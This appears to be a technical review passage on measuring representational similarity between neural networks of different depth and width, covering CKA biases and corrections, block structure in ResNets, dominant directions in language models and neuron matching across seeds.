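The score falls because directions with high variance dominate it. Nguyen and colleagues make this visible by rewriting CKA in terms of principal components, the perpendicular directions along which a layer's activations vary most:

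CKA = Σᵢⱼ λᵢμⱼ⟨*u*ᵢ, *v*ⱼ⟩² / (√Σᵢλᵢ² √Σⱼμⱼ²)

The *u*ᵢ and *v*ⱼ are the components of the two layers, scaled to length 1, and λᵢ and μⱼ are proportional to their variances. Agreement between two components counts in proportion to the product of their variances. In the example, tripling the second column gives it nine times the variance of the first, or 90 per cent of the total.

A few directions can dominate CKA in real networks too. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, compared vision models with language models and found that three directions carried 80 per cent of the weight in CKA. Measured by CKA, agreement between the two kinds of model was 83 to 92 per cent of the agreement between pairs of vision models. On a score that ranks all distances between inputs, the figure was only 51 to 58 per cent. Two networks can therefore have a high CKA and still disagree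 substantially in the remaining directions, and a low CKA may come from a single large direction unrelated to the finding under test.

### What the score ignores

Rotating or reflecting a layer's activations does not change CKA. Neither does renumbering the layer's units, which is a special case of this, or multiplying all the activations by the same number. Other invertible linear maps, such as stretching the activations in one direction, do change it.

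Kornblith and colleagues deliberately chose a measure that is sensitive to stretching. Earlier measures based on canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which finds the best-correlated combinations of units in two layers, are unaffected by stretching and would give both versions of the example a score of 1. But a measure that is unaffected by every invertible linear map can't distinguish between sufficiently wide layers. If a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs, and its activations are linearly independent, some linear map will turn them into any other such set of activations, so all such layers get the same score. Kornblith and colleagues add that scale matters in training, since gradient descent learns first along directions of high variance, and that the largest principal components are similar in networks trained from different seeds.

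The choice has a drawback, because the next layer of a network can undo a stretch. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, study this in a linear autoencoder, a network without non-linear functions that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. Many of its solutions are equally good and differ only by a linear map that the output layer reverses. Under plain gradient descent, the initial weights determine which solution a run reaches, so runs with different seeds can reach different solutions however much data they train on. In the experiments, none of 48 pairs of runs came within 0.01 of a perfect CKA at any finite amount of data. With weight decay, a penalty on large weights, runs agreed reliably from 4,096 training examples.

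Results were more mixed for image classifiers that the theory doesn't cover, though weight decay again removed the extra disagreement in distances that came from the final linear layer. Testing whether a finding holds across sizes therefore means using the same weight decay for every network and judging the CKA between two sizes against the CKA between two networks of the same size trained from different seeds.

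### Finding corresponding layers

To compare a 12-layer network with a 24-layer one, a researcher can compute CKA for all 288 pairs of layers and plot the scores as a heatmap, with one network's layers along each axis. The high scores show which layers correspond. If layers match by relative depth, the high scores form a line from one corner to the opposite one, pairing layer 6 of the small network with layer 12 of the large one. If they match by layer number, layer 6 pairs with layer 6 and the line stops at layer 12 of the large network. If they match by distance from the output, the line runs from layer 13 to layer 24 of the large network.

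Kornblith and colleagues tested CKA on networks of identical shape trained from different seeds, where each layer should be most similar to the same layer in the other network. CKA identified these pairs reliably, but the CCA measures did not. CKA also identified corresponding layers in networks of different widths.

Neighbouring layers tend to be similar, so the bright line in the heatmap is usually a broad band, and a layer's best match can shift by a layer or two between seeds. A heatmap comparing two seeds of the same size shows how broad the band is when the true correspondence is known. If a network has block structure, many layers match about equally well, so the best match is not very informative.

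### Why larger networks look more alike by chance

The formula above gives high scores to unrelated layers when there are few inputs and many units. In a very wide layer of random activations, any two inputs have nearly perpendicular activation vectors. *K* and *L* are then both close to multiples of the identity matrix, with near-zeros off the diagonal, so CKA approaches 1 even though the layers are unrelated.

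Shi and colleagues give the exact average score when one network's inputs are shuffled at random:

chance level = √(*P*ₓ*P*ᵧ) / (*n* − 1)

*P* is a layer's participation ratio, (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ², which measures how many directions its variance is spread over. In the first version of the four-input example, *P* is 1 for *X* and 2 for *Y*, so the chance level is √2/3 ≈ 0.47. Of the 24 possible shuffles, 16 give a CKA of 0.71 and 8 give 0, which also average to 0.47. The original score of 0.71 is therefore no evidence that the two layers are related.

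For random activations of width *d* on *n* inputs, the participation ratio is about *nd*/(*n* + *d*) and the chance level is about *d*/(*n* + *d*). With 1,024 inputs, the chance level is about 0.20 at a width of 256, 0.50 at 1,024 and 0.89 at 8,192. Trained layers usually concentrate their variance in fewer directions, which lowers the chance level, but it can still differ greatly between a small model and a large one.

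Depth adds a second bias. Researchers often summarise the similarity of two networks by the highest score over all pairs of layers. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs and two 48-layer networks have 2,304, so the deeper networks are more likely to get a high score by chance. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) analyses both biases. In its simulations with purely random layers, the maximum rose steadily as the networks went from 2 layers to 128. Both biases make larger networks look more alike, so similarity can appear to increase with size even when it doesn't.

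The simplest of three remedies is to use more inputs, but the compute required becomes large. At a width of 1,024, lowering the chance level for random activations to 0.05 takes about 19,000 inputs.

The second is an unbiased estimator. Much of the spurious agreement comes from the diagonals of *K* and *L*, where each input is compared with itself and always scores high. Nguyen and colleagues set the diagonals to zero and replace the sum of products in the numerator and denominator of CKA with

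HSIC₁ = [Σᵢⱼ*K*ᵢⱼ*L*ᵢⱼ + *S*ₖ*S*ₗ/((*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)) − (2/(*n* − 2)) Σᵢ*r*ᵢ*s*ᵢ] / (*n*(*n* − 3))

where *r*ᵢ and *s*ᵢ are the row totals of the two tables and *S*ₖ and *S*ₗ are their grand totals. They average this quantity over batches of 256 inputs, taken from ten passes through the test set, and only then form the ratio. The expected value of HSIC₁ does not depend on the batch size, so a computer never has to hold the activations for the whole dataset in memory.

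Under shuffling, the unbiased version of CKA averages exactly zero at any width, with a standard deviation of √(2/(*n*(*n* − 3))) for a single batch of *n* inputs. The standard deviation is about 0.001 for 1,024 inputs, but 0.71 for four. The first version of the example scores 0.50, which is less than one standard deviation from zero for four inputs.

The third remedy works for any similarity score. Gröger and colleagues shuffle the rows of one network's representation, so that its response to a cat lines up with the other network's response to a truck, and recompute the score. After 200 shuffles they sort the 201 scores, including the real one, and take the 191st as a threshold τ. The calibrated score is

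(score − τ) / (1 − τ)

or zero if the score is below the threshold. Suppose a wide pair of networks scores 0.60 with a threshold of 0.45, and a narrow pair scores 0.50 with a threshold of 0.20. The calibrated scores are 0.27 and 0.38, so the narrow pair turns out to be more alike.

When the result is a maximum over layers, Gröger and colleagues apply each shuffle to all layers at once and recompute the maximum, so that the threshold accounts for how high the maximum can get by chance. Calibrating each pair of layers separately and then taking the maximum left some inflation. For CKA between single layers, their method closely matched the analytical correction in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024).

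Shuffling assumes that the inputs are interchangeable. If the rows are tokens from a set of documents, a researcher should shuffle whole documents, because tokens from the same document resemble each other. Even a score above the shuffled baseline may reflect similarity that comes from the inputs rather than from training. Two photographs with nearly identical pixels will have similar activations even in an untrained network, so untrained networks of the same shapes are a useful second baseline.

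### Do models grow more alike with scale?

These corrections matter for a prominent claim about model size. Huh, Cheung and colleagues propose in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) that neural networks trained on different data, for different purposes, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They expect larger models to converge more, for three reasons. A larger network can represent more functions, so it is more likely to be able to reach the best solution. Training on more tasks rules out more of the alternatives. They also argue that networks favour simple solutions, larger ones more strongly. If they are right, a finding about how a layer arranges inputs should hold better between two large models than between two small ones.

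"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" mainly compares language models with vision models. The test uses 1,024 images from Wikipedia and their captions. A vision model processes the images, a language model processes the captions, and the score is the average fraction of each item's ten nearest neighbours the two models share. Better language models shared more neighbours with vision models. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on a wide range of tasks were also more similar to each other.

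The highest score between language and vision was only about 0.16, or 1.6 neighbours out of ten, against a chance level of 0.01. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and a perfect score of 1 is noise or a real difference. They also note that their mathematical argument assumes that images and text carry the same information, which is not true of real images and captions.

Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison with calibration on 204 pairs of vision and language models. The width of the representations ranged from 0.19 to 8 times the number of inputs, so chance levels could differ greatly. Calibration lowered the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45. Neighbour overlap kept a correlation of about 0.85, which makes sense because its chance level, *k*/(*n* − 1) for *k* neighbours and *n* inputs, does not depend on width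 or depth. A version of CKA that emphasises short distances showed no alignment after calibration.

Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on how far apart those inputs are. They call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis. They say the trend in CKA largely disappeared, although a correlation of 0.45 remains.

Two replies complicate this conclusion from opposite directions. Koepke and colleagues argue that even the remaining agreement is coarse. In a collection of only 1,024 items, an item's ten nearest neighbours, the nearest 1 per cent, may not be much like it. When they enlarged the collection to 15 million items, overlap between a language model and a vision model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. The overlap stayed stable when they always took the nearest 1 per cent.

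The trend with ability followed the same pattern. In a collection of a million items, it was present for the nearest 1 per cent but absent for the nearest ten items. Koepke and colleagues also tested newer language models. On reasoning benchmarks, a line fitted to the 2024 models predicted the newer models' alignment with vision less accurately than those models' own average did. On two benchmarks closer to plain language prediction, the old trend partly continued.

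Shi and colleagues argue that calibration may have removed a real trend in CKA. The threshold for a maximum over layers follows the highest chance level of any pair of layers, and that pair need not be the one that produced the real maximum. If one layer in each larger model spreads its variance over more directions, the threshold can rise faster than the score. They measure the trend by the rank correlation between a language model's size and its score, averaged over vision models.

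| Language model family | Trend in maximum CKA | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

In all four families, the threshold followed the highest chance level, as it should if the argument is correct. When Shi and colleagues fixed the layer in advance, at mid-depth or at the end, the trend in calibrated CKA kept its direction in every family. Calibration changed the trends in unbiased CKA and neighbour overlap by at most 0.06. Shi and colleagues conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

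LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA contribute only three model sizes each, too few for a statistically significant trend. The trends also depend on preprocessing. Huh and colleagues limit extreme activations before comparing models. When Shi and colleagues left out that step, the mid-depth trends for BLOOMZ reversed, from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for neighbour overlap. Even the trend that remained after calibration may therefore not hold under different preprocessing.

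*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) looks for global agreement in minimum spanning trees, the shortest sets of links that connect all the inputs. Shi and colleagues found that about 88 per cent of the links shared between vision and language models join an input to its nearest neighbour, so this measure adds little to neighbour overlap. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) suggests that some of the apparent alignment is spurious correlation. That fairly describes much of the uncorrected CKA, but neighbour overlap in the original test was many times its chance level.

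Agreement between language and vision models is a harder test than a comparison of sizes needs, because two sizes of one language model read the same text. Koepke and colleagues also compared some models within the same medium, such as OpenLLaMA with 3 billion and 13 billion parameters. Overlap in these pairs stayed between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections, where overlap between language and vision nearly vanished. Shi and colleagues likewise found that overlap between seeds of one Pythia model hardly changed as they added inputs. Fine-grained agreement between sizes of one model family is therefore plausible, but none of these studies varied depth or width alone.

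### Choosing a measure for the finding

*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that tests 24 similarity measures on cases where the right answer is more or less known. Two of its six tests check whether networks that a measure scores as similar also have similar accuracy or make similar predictions. Three check whether a measure can separate groups of networks trained differently: on partly random labels, on data with misleading shortcuts, or on altered copies of the inputs. The last checks whether a measure scores nearby layers as more alike than distant ones.

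No measure was best overall. CKA ranked first for language models, eighth for vision models and eleventh for networks that process graphs. The best measure for vision models was Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of neighbours two layers share by the number that appear in either layer's list of neighbours.

The ranking of measures can reverse between tests in the same domain, so the test closest to the finding is a better guide than the overall ranking. In an 18-layer ResNet, CKA similarity tracked the distance between layers with a correlation of 0.87, against 0.55 for Jaccard, so CKA is the better choice for matching layers there. In BERT models trained to judge film reviews, Jaccard was better at separating networks by their use of shortcuts (0.64 against 0.38, where 1 is perfect), while CKA was better at separating them by how random their training labels were (0.59 against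 0.35). The benchmark is limited here because it mostly uses the last hidden layer. It also compares networks of the same architecture, so it does not show which measure works best across sizes.

Neighbour overlap suits a finding about which inputs a layer groups together. It depends only on the order of distances, so a distortion that stretches long distances more than short ones lowers CKA but leaves the overlap unchanged. It can still miss information to which CKA also gives too little weight. In the second version of the four-input example, input 1 is closest to input 3 in *X* but to input 2 in *Y*, and the nearest-neighbour overlap is zero. When comparing results from datasets of different sizes, researchers should keep *k*/*n* fixed rather than *k*.

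Model stitching tests whether one network can use another's representation. As Huh and colleagues describe the method, a researcher runs an input through the first layers of one network, converts the activations with a linear map plus a constant, and feeds them to the remaining layers of a second network. The researcher trains only the map, then measures the combined network's accuracy. The map can convert 256 numbers into 1,024, so the networks may differ in width. They may also differ in depth, and the researcher can connect layer 6 of a 12-layer network to layer 12 of a 24-layer network to test whether layers match by relative depth. Lenc and Vedaldi used stitching in 2015 to show that early layers of image networks are more interchangeable than later ones.

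Unlike CKA, stitching depends on direction. In the example, a map from *Y* to *X* only has to keep the first column, but no map from *X* can recover *Y*'s second column. Stitching a wide network into a narrow one and then the reverse can thus show that one representation contains the other. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) includes a related method that takes less compute, which fits the map by least squares to reproduce the second layer's activations and scores the fit. By this score, *Y* predicts all the variance in *X*, while *X* predicts half the variance in the first version of *Y* and a tenth in the second.

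A good stitching result can overstate similarity, because training may adapt the map to the task. Stitching from an untrained network of the same shape shows how much accuracy the map and the remaining layers can achieve without a learned representation. Koepke and colleagues cite two studies from 2025 in which networks remained functionally compatible even though their internal representations were misaligned.

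Probe transfer tests a single property. A researcher trains a linear probe to detect plural subjects in one network, fits a linear map from the second network's layer to the first's using other sentences, and applies the unchanged probe to the converted activations. If the probe still works, the second network contains the information and encodes it along the direction predicted by the general correspondence between the layers. Training a new probe on the second network would show only that the information is there. The sentences used to fit the map should not all be about plurals, or the map may learn the property.

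| Method | Finding it can test | What it cannot settle |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | Two layers arrange inputs alike overall; which layers correspond | Whether low-variance features agree |
| Neighbour overlap | Two layers group the same inputs together, at a chosen scale | Whether distances agree |
| Stitching | One network's later layers can work from the other's representation | Whether both networks computed it in the same way |
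| Probe transfer | A named property lies along corresponding directions | Whether either network uses it |

None of these methods can test which attention heads form a circuit or which algorithm a network computes, because different components can produce the same representation. To test those findings, researchers must compare the components themselves and intervene on them.

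## Layer representations in wider and deeper image networks

In 2020, Nguyen and colleagues ran the main controlled test of how depth and width affect a network's layer representations, asking whether wide and deep networks learn the same things. In large ResNets, they discovered block structure, a long run of layers with nearly identical representations. Their results differ for layers inside and outside this structure.

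### The networks

Nguyen and colleagues trained ResNets on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar set of small photographs in a hundred classes. To study depth, they trained networks with 32, 44, 56, 110 and 164 layers and the standard number of channels. To study width, they multiplied the channels by 1, 2, 4, 8 and 10 in networks with 14, 20, 26 and 38 layers. (ResNet-38 (10×) has 38 layers and ten times the standard number of channels.) They trained each shape from ten random seeds to compare representations and from 200 to compare predictions. Each run made 300 passes through the training set.

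This study is close to an ideal size check because it changes one dimension at a time, includes small networks and uses enough seeds to show the ordinary variation between seeds. But its networks with more than 38 layers all have the standard width, so it can't show how width affects very deep networks. It also didn't use µP, so some of the differences between widths could come from the training recipe.

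The structural changes came with modest changes in accuracy. Increasing depth from 32 to 164 layers raised CIFAR-10 accuracy from 93.5 to 94.4 per cent, and widening the 14-layer network tenfold raised it from 92.0 to 96.0 per cent.

### When block structure appears

For each network, the team computed CKA between every pair of its layers and plotted the scores as a heatmap. Small networks gave a checkerboard, because the outputs of residual additions resemble one another more than they resemble the values computed between additions. As the networks grew deeper or wider, a large square of uniformly high scores appeared, usually in the last two of the three stages. Its size and position varied between seeds, but it was present in every seed of the large networks. It also appeared in wide networks without residual connections. (Very deep networks train badly without them, so the researchers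 tested only width there.)

The depth and width at which block structure appears vary with the training data. On CIFAR-100, networks of standard width needed more layers to develop it than on CIFAR-10, so the researchers added networks with 218 and 224 layers. With less training data, block structure appeared in shallower and narrower networks on both datasets. The researchers conclude that it depends on a network's capacity relative to the data. A report that an architecture lacks block structure is therefore incomplete without the size of the training set.

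### One dominant direction

Because CKA favours high-variance directions, a single very large one can decide the score. Suppose that one principal component carries 90 per cent of the variance in each of two layers, and that ten smaller components carry 1 per cent each. If the layers share the large component and disagree completely on the other ten, CKA is

0.9² / (0.9² + 10 × 0.01²) ≈ 0.999

If they agree on the ten small components but not on the large one, it is about 0.001.

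Nguyen and colleagues found that block structure comes from the first principal component of the activations. Inside the block, this component explained most of the variance and stayed nearly the same from layer to layer. When they removed it and recomputed CKA, the block almost disappeared. In small networks, the first component explained much less of the variance, and removing it made little difference to the CKA heatmap.

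The ReLU units inside the block output zero about as often as those elsewhere, so each layer still applies a non-linear function to its input. But two experiments suggest that much of this computation doesn't help the network classify images.

In the first experiment, the team trained a linear probe on each layer to predict the image's class. Probe accuracy rose steadily through networks without block structure but hardly rose inside a block. In the second experiment, they deleted residual stacks one at a time, starting from the end of each stage, and left the residual connections in place so that the input to a deleted stack passed straight on. Deleting stacks from the middle stage had little effect on accuracy in a network with block structure but lowered it in networks without. The size of the effect differed between seeds and seemed to depend on how large and clear the block was.

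### Which representations match across networks

Outside the block structure, representations were similar across seeds and architectures. The heatmap comparing two ResNet-38 (1×) networks trained from different seeds looked much like the heatmap comparing one of them with itself. Between wide and deep networks that had similar accuracy and no block structure, the most similar layers were at about the same relative depth.

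Representations inside block structure did not match those of any other network. They differed even between two networks of the same shape trained from different seeds, so depth and width cannot fully explain the differences between wide and deep networks. A size check on a large network should therefore start with a plot of the similarity between its layers. If the layer of interest lies inside a block, a low CKA with a larger network is weak evidence about the effect of size.

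By contrast, Kornblith and colleagues had earlier found that corresponding layers became more similar between seeds as networks widened, with the early layers converging first. Their networks may have been too small, relative to their training data, to develop block structure. Vyas and colleagues also found close agreement between wide networks, but they used µP and mostly avoided repeating data, while Nguyen's team trained for 300 passes over the same 50,000 images. These findings can be consistent with those of Nguyen's team if block structure depends on a network's capacity relative to its data.

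### Different errors at equal accuracy

Wide and deep networks can also make different mistakes even when they are equally accurate. On CIFAR-10, 200 ResNet-62 (1×) networks averaged 94.09 per cent accuracy and 200 ResNet-14 (2×) networks averaged 94.08. For each test image, Nguyen and colleagues counted how many networks in a group of 100 classified it correctly. These counts differed much more between the two shapes than between two groups of the same shape. Larger networks did better on many images but classified some correctly less often than smaller networks did.

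For ImageNet, the team started from a 50-layer ResNet and changed only its third stage, either lengthening it from 6 residual stacks to 17, for 83 layers in total, or making it 2.8 times as wide. Accuracy averaged 78.00 per cent for the deep version and 77.97 per cent for the wide one. At the 5 per cent level, their accuracy differed significantly in 419 of the 1,000 classes, compared with about 50 expected by chance.

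| ImageNet classes | Wide (%) | Deep (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Structures and geological formations (68 classes) | 74.9 | 74.6 |
| Consumer goods (62 classes) | 72.1 | 72.4 |
| Dogs (118 classes) | 81.6 | 81.6 |

The wide networks were slightly better at scenes, such as seashores and libraries, and the deep ones at consumer goods. With dozens of seeds per shape, even tiny differences are statistically significant. ImageNet has 50 validation images per class, so a gap of 0.3 percentage points over 68 classes is about ten images out of 3,400. Class membership accounted for only 11 per cent of the variance in accuracy differences between individual images, so most of the disagreement is about particular images rather than whole classes. The study doesn't trace these errors to any hidden layer, so they may be unrelated to block structure.

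### The images behind the block

The dominant component was puzzling because a whole run of layers shared it, but networks trained from different seeds did not. *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2022) traced it to a few test images whose values along the component were orders of magnitude larger than those of most images. The same images had these large values in every layer of the block, and they looked alike. They had blue backgrounds in one ResNet-164 and white backgrounds in another trained from a different seed. In networks trained on microscope images of tissue, the images with large values had clear pink backgrounds or large dark spots.

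To check that the background was responsible, the team filled each image with the colour of its top-left pixel. Plain blue images activated the first network even more strongly than the photographs had, and plain white ones much less. The network trained from the second seed showed the reverse. Each network had learned a different real property of the dataset.

The researchers then recalculated CKA for the same networks without the most dominant images. Removing 10 per cent of the test images eliminated the block in all three ResNet-164 runs they examined, and in one run 1 per cent was enough. The layers therefore did not represent the other images almost identically. This changes how to interpret the original heatmaps, but it doesn't account for the result of the deletion experiment. Accuracy is averaged over all test images, so it would have fallen if deleting layers had harmed predictions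 for most of them.

Block structure forms early in training. In a 110-layer network, the first principal component explained most of the variance after about 30 training steps, and the heatmap changed little after epoch 20 of 300. The dominant images kept changing until much later, so a researcher who compared only the heatmaps of two checkpoints would conclude too early that the representations had settled.

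Changes to the training recipe can prevent block structure without making the network smaller. Nguyen and colleagues added a penalty that applied whenever the first principal component explained more than 20 per cent of a layer's variance. The block disappeared, and accuracy rose by 0.1 to 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 and from 80.5 to 81.1 per cent for ResNet-38 (10×) on CIFAR-100. Shake-Shake regularization, which mixes parallel branches of the network in random proportions during training, also eliminated the block at every size tested. Random colour changes to the training images reduced it. Pretraining on other data and using a batch size of 16 instead of 128 also reduced it, though blocks remained visible in the largest networks.

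The penalty, Shake-Shake and pretraining also made representations more similar across seeds. The finding that large networks learn representations unique to each seed therefore applies to ordinary training on small datasets, and other training methods can change it. The small gains in accuracy are weaker evidence that block structure is harmful because, as the researchers point out, each method may improve a network in other ways.

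### Dependence on the measure

Linear CKA is especially sensitive to a few inputs with very large activations. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey, describes work by Davari and colleagues, who altered several layers' representations to produce CKA scores chosen in advance while barely changing the network's behavior. According to *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, the same researchers showed that CKA responds strongly when a subset of the inputs shifts together. Images with blue backgrounds and very large activations are a naturally occurring example of such a subset.

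In 2022 Nguyen and colleagues repeated their analysis with two other measures of similarity between inputs: cosine similarity, which ignores the size of the activations, and the RBF kernel, which treats all distant inputs as about equally dissimilar. The choice of measure hardly mattered for a small network. For large networks the heatmaps looked quite different, and linear CKA produced the strongest blocks. When the team removed the dominant images, the blocks disappeared under every measure and the heatmaps looked similar again. Linear CKA therefore exaggerates block structure, but the unusual images that produce it are not an artifact of that measure.

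In *Subspace Clustering Based Analysis of Neural Networks*, Saini, Devineni and Papalexakis (2021) approximated each input's activations in a layer as a weighted sum of the activations of a few other inputs. The weights gave them a graph for each layer, showing which inputs help to reconstruct which, and they compared these graphs using CKA.

Their results agree with the ResNet study on depth and data. Blocks of similar layers became more distinct as networks deepened, and a 36-layer ResNet had clearer blocks when trained on only 5 per cent of CIFAR-10. Their 29-layer VGG, a design without residual connections, is poor evidence about depth because its blocks may reflect failed training. Its accuracy was only 62 per cent, against 94 per cent for the 16-layer version. Their ResNets with 36, 53 and 104 layers are better evidence, since all three reached 93 or 94 per cent.

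The two studies disagree about width. Saini and colleagues found the same three blocks in 64-layer ResNets with 2, 6 and 10 times the standard width, and they note the contrast with Nguyen's results. At least two explanations could reconcile the studies. Saini's narrowest network, with 64 layers and double width, may already have been large enough for block structure, whereas Nguyen's width series started with much smaller networks. The three blocks may also be the network's three stages. Kornblith and colleagues had already observed that layers within a stage of a ResNet are more similar than layers in different stages, and that would be true at any width. Repeating the subspace analysis on ResNet-38 at widths 1 and 10, with and without the dominant images, would help decide between these explanations.

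*Hierarchical nucleation in deep neural networks* (2020) tracked each image's nearest neighbours through a 152-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet. Half of the neighbours changed over about 20 layers in one middle stage and about 30 in the next, but within a single layer in the last stage. Adjacent middle layers are therefore very similar by this measure too, but the differences add up, which doesn't fit a long run of interchangeable representations. The study covers only one network size.

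### Dominant directions in transformers

In a 2021 summary of their first study, Nguyen and colleagues wrote that it was an open question whether block structure occurs outside image classification. Language models also have dominant directions, but these come from particular tokens and do not clearly grow with model size.

In many language models, a few entries in the vector of a text's first token become thousands of times larger than usual. Researchers call these massive activations. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, prove that one such token is enough to create a dominant direction. If *M* is the squared length of its vector and *R* is the sum of the squared lengths of all the others, a single direction carries at least

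*M* / (*M* + *R*)

of the total. If the first token's vector is 1,000 times as long as each of 999 others, this is 1,000,000/1,000,999, or 99.9 per cent. The proof doesn't subtract the mean first, as CKA does, but the effect also appears in centered activations.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues tested the cause directly in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 by removing what the first layer's fully connected network adds to the first token. With this removed, a measure of how evenly the total is spread over directions stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) explains why the effect extends over so many layers. One or two early steps write the massive activations into the residual stream, later steps add amounts hundreds or thousands of times smaller to the same entries, and a few steps near the end cancel them. The layers in between therefore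 all contain the same enormous component, much like the layers inside a ResNet's block.

The relation to size is different in language models, however. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) reports that the first principal component accounts for 70 to 99.9 per cent of the variance in the middle layer of each of ten models.

| Model | Share of variance along the first component (%) |
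|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 93.4 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 96.4 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 95.7 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 78.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 70.0 |

The smallest model in the table already has a strongly dominant direction, and the direction is weaker in the larger Gemma model than in the smaller one. Leaving out the first token, which is equivalent to leaving out the dominant images, reduced the dominant direction's share from 97 to 3 per cent in Llama 3.1 8B, but the share remained at 99.7 per cent in Qwen 2.5 7B. Excluding the first token is sensible before comparing language models by CKA, but researchers need to check that it weakened the dominant direction.

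Heatmaps of transformers show blocks of similar layers. *Sliding-Window Merging for Compacting Patch-Redundant Layers in LLMs* (2025) finds them in the middle layers of three Llama-type models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The blocks can have very sharp boundaries even in a shallow network. *Fixed-Point Masked Generative Modeling* (2026) analyses a 12-layer model that generates text by filling in masked tokens. In that model, CKA averages 0.998 among layers 6 to 12 but is only 0.162 between layers 5 and 6.

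Outliers account for only part of this similarity. *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compared layers by the cosine similarity of each token's vectors. Setting one outlier channel to zero removed much of the similarity in LLaDA, another model that fills in masked tokens, but removing the largest outlier in Llama 3.1 8B barely changed it. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* suggests a second cause. In Pythia models, the average angle by which a middle layer turns a token's vector is roughly inversely proportional to the model's depth. This holds for typical tokens, not only the first ones. Adjacent layers in a deeper model are therefore more alike because each layer turns the vectors less, although Pythia's deeper models are usually wider too.

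Training methods may also have different effects in transformers. *Block-Recurrent Dynamics in Vision Transformers* (2025) finds runs of similar layers in image transformers of several sizes, and reports that stochastic depth, which skips random layers during training, strengthens this pattern. In ResNets, the random mixing of Shake-Shake eliminated the block of similar layers.

None of these studies varies a transformer's depth or width alone while tracking the similarity of its layers. In *Effective Does Not Mean Useful*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) vary depth and width separately, but they study attention heads rather than layers. They remove one head, rescale another in the same layer to compensate, and measure what fraction of the damage this repairs. In an image transformer, the similarity of two heads' outputs had almost no correlation (0.01) with how well rescaling one made up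 for removing the other. Similar representations are therefore weak evidence that a component is redundant, and deletion experiments are needed to show redundancy.

Chen and colleagues then trained GPT-2-style language models of five shapes on the same data. Higher scores in the table mean that heads can replace one another more easily.

| Shape | Best substitute among all heads in the layer | Best of two candidates |
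|---|---|---|
| 12 layers, width 576 | 0.188 | 0.114 |
| 12 layers, width 768 | 0.213 | 0.124 |
| 12 layers, width 1,152 | 0.252 | 0.133 |
| 9 layers, width 768 | 0.241 | 0.126 |
| 18 layers, width 768 | 0.215 | 0.133 |

They emphasise the first column of scores, in which widening the 768-unit model makes heads more replaceable and deepening it hardly does. But the wider models also have more heads per layer (18 in the widest, instead of 12), so each head has more possible substitutes. When the number of possible substitutes is fixed at two, widening the model raises the score by 0.008 and deepening it raises the score by 0.009. Most of the apparent difference between width and depth therefore comes from the number of heads, and the remaining changes are so small that distinguishing them from chance would require several seeds per shape.

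## Neurons and features in networks of different size

Two layers can be similar as measured by CKA or stitching even if no unit in one resembles any unit in the other, because CKA ignores rotations and a stitching map can undo them. A claim that one neuron detects commas, or that one direction represents Canada, therefore needs a separate test.

### Matching neurons between seeds

The usual test is to run the same inputs through both networks and correlate the activations of each neuron in one with those of every neuron in the other. This works at any width, because each neuron's activations form a list with one entry per input. The researcher then pairs each neuron with the neuron in the other network that correlates most strongly with it.

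*Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015) matched units across four image networks of identical shape, trained on ImageNet from different seeds. Their accuracies were between 58.7 and 58.8 per cent. In the first layer, the correlation between a unit and its best match in another network ranged from nearly 1, a near-perfect match, to about 0.3, a weak one. Later convolutional layers showed a similar spread.

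Li and colleagues also tried pairing the units strictly one to one. Most well-matched units kept their partner, but others ended up with a much worse one. This may be because one network uses six units to represent faces and another uses five, which leaves one unit without a partner. Unequal widths also leave units without partners, so it is better to let several units share a partner.

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, set a stricter test for language models. They compared five seeds of GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers and a width of 1,024, on 100 million tokens. For each neuron *i* in the first model's fully connected layers, they calculated

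excess correlation = mean over the other models of (max ρ − max ρ̄)

max ρ is the neuron's highest correlation with any neuron in another model, and max ρ̄ is the highest after a random rotation of that model's layers. If individual neurons were no more meaningful than arbitrary directions, the two would be about equal. Subtracting max ρ̄ from max ρ also corrects for the number of candidate neurons, as calibration does for a maximum over layers.

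Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5, a threshold they admit is arbitrary. Of 98,304 neurons, 1,253 qualified, or 1.3 per cent. The share was also 1.3 per cent in Pythia 160M, but 4.2 per cent in GPT-2 small. They suggest that universal neurons may become rarer as models grow, but leave the question open. Size cannot be the whole explanation, because Pythia 160M has the same depth and width as GPT-2 small but less than a third of its share of universal neurons.

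Changing the seed is about the smallest change possible, so these shares are a rough ceiling on the share of neurons that would match across sizes. Finding that 1 per cent of neurons matched between two widths of GPT-2 medium would not be evidence that width matters.

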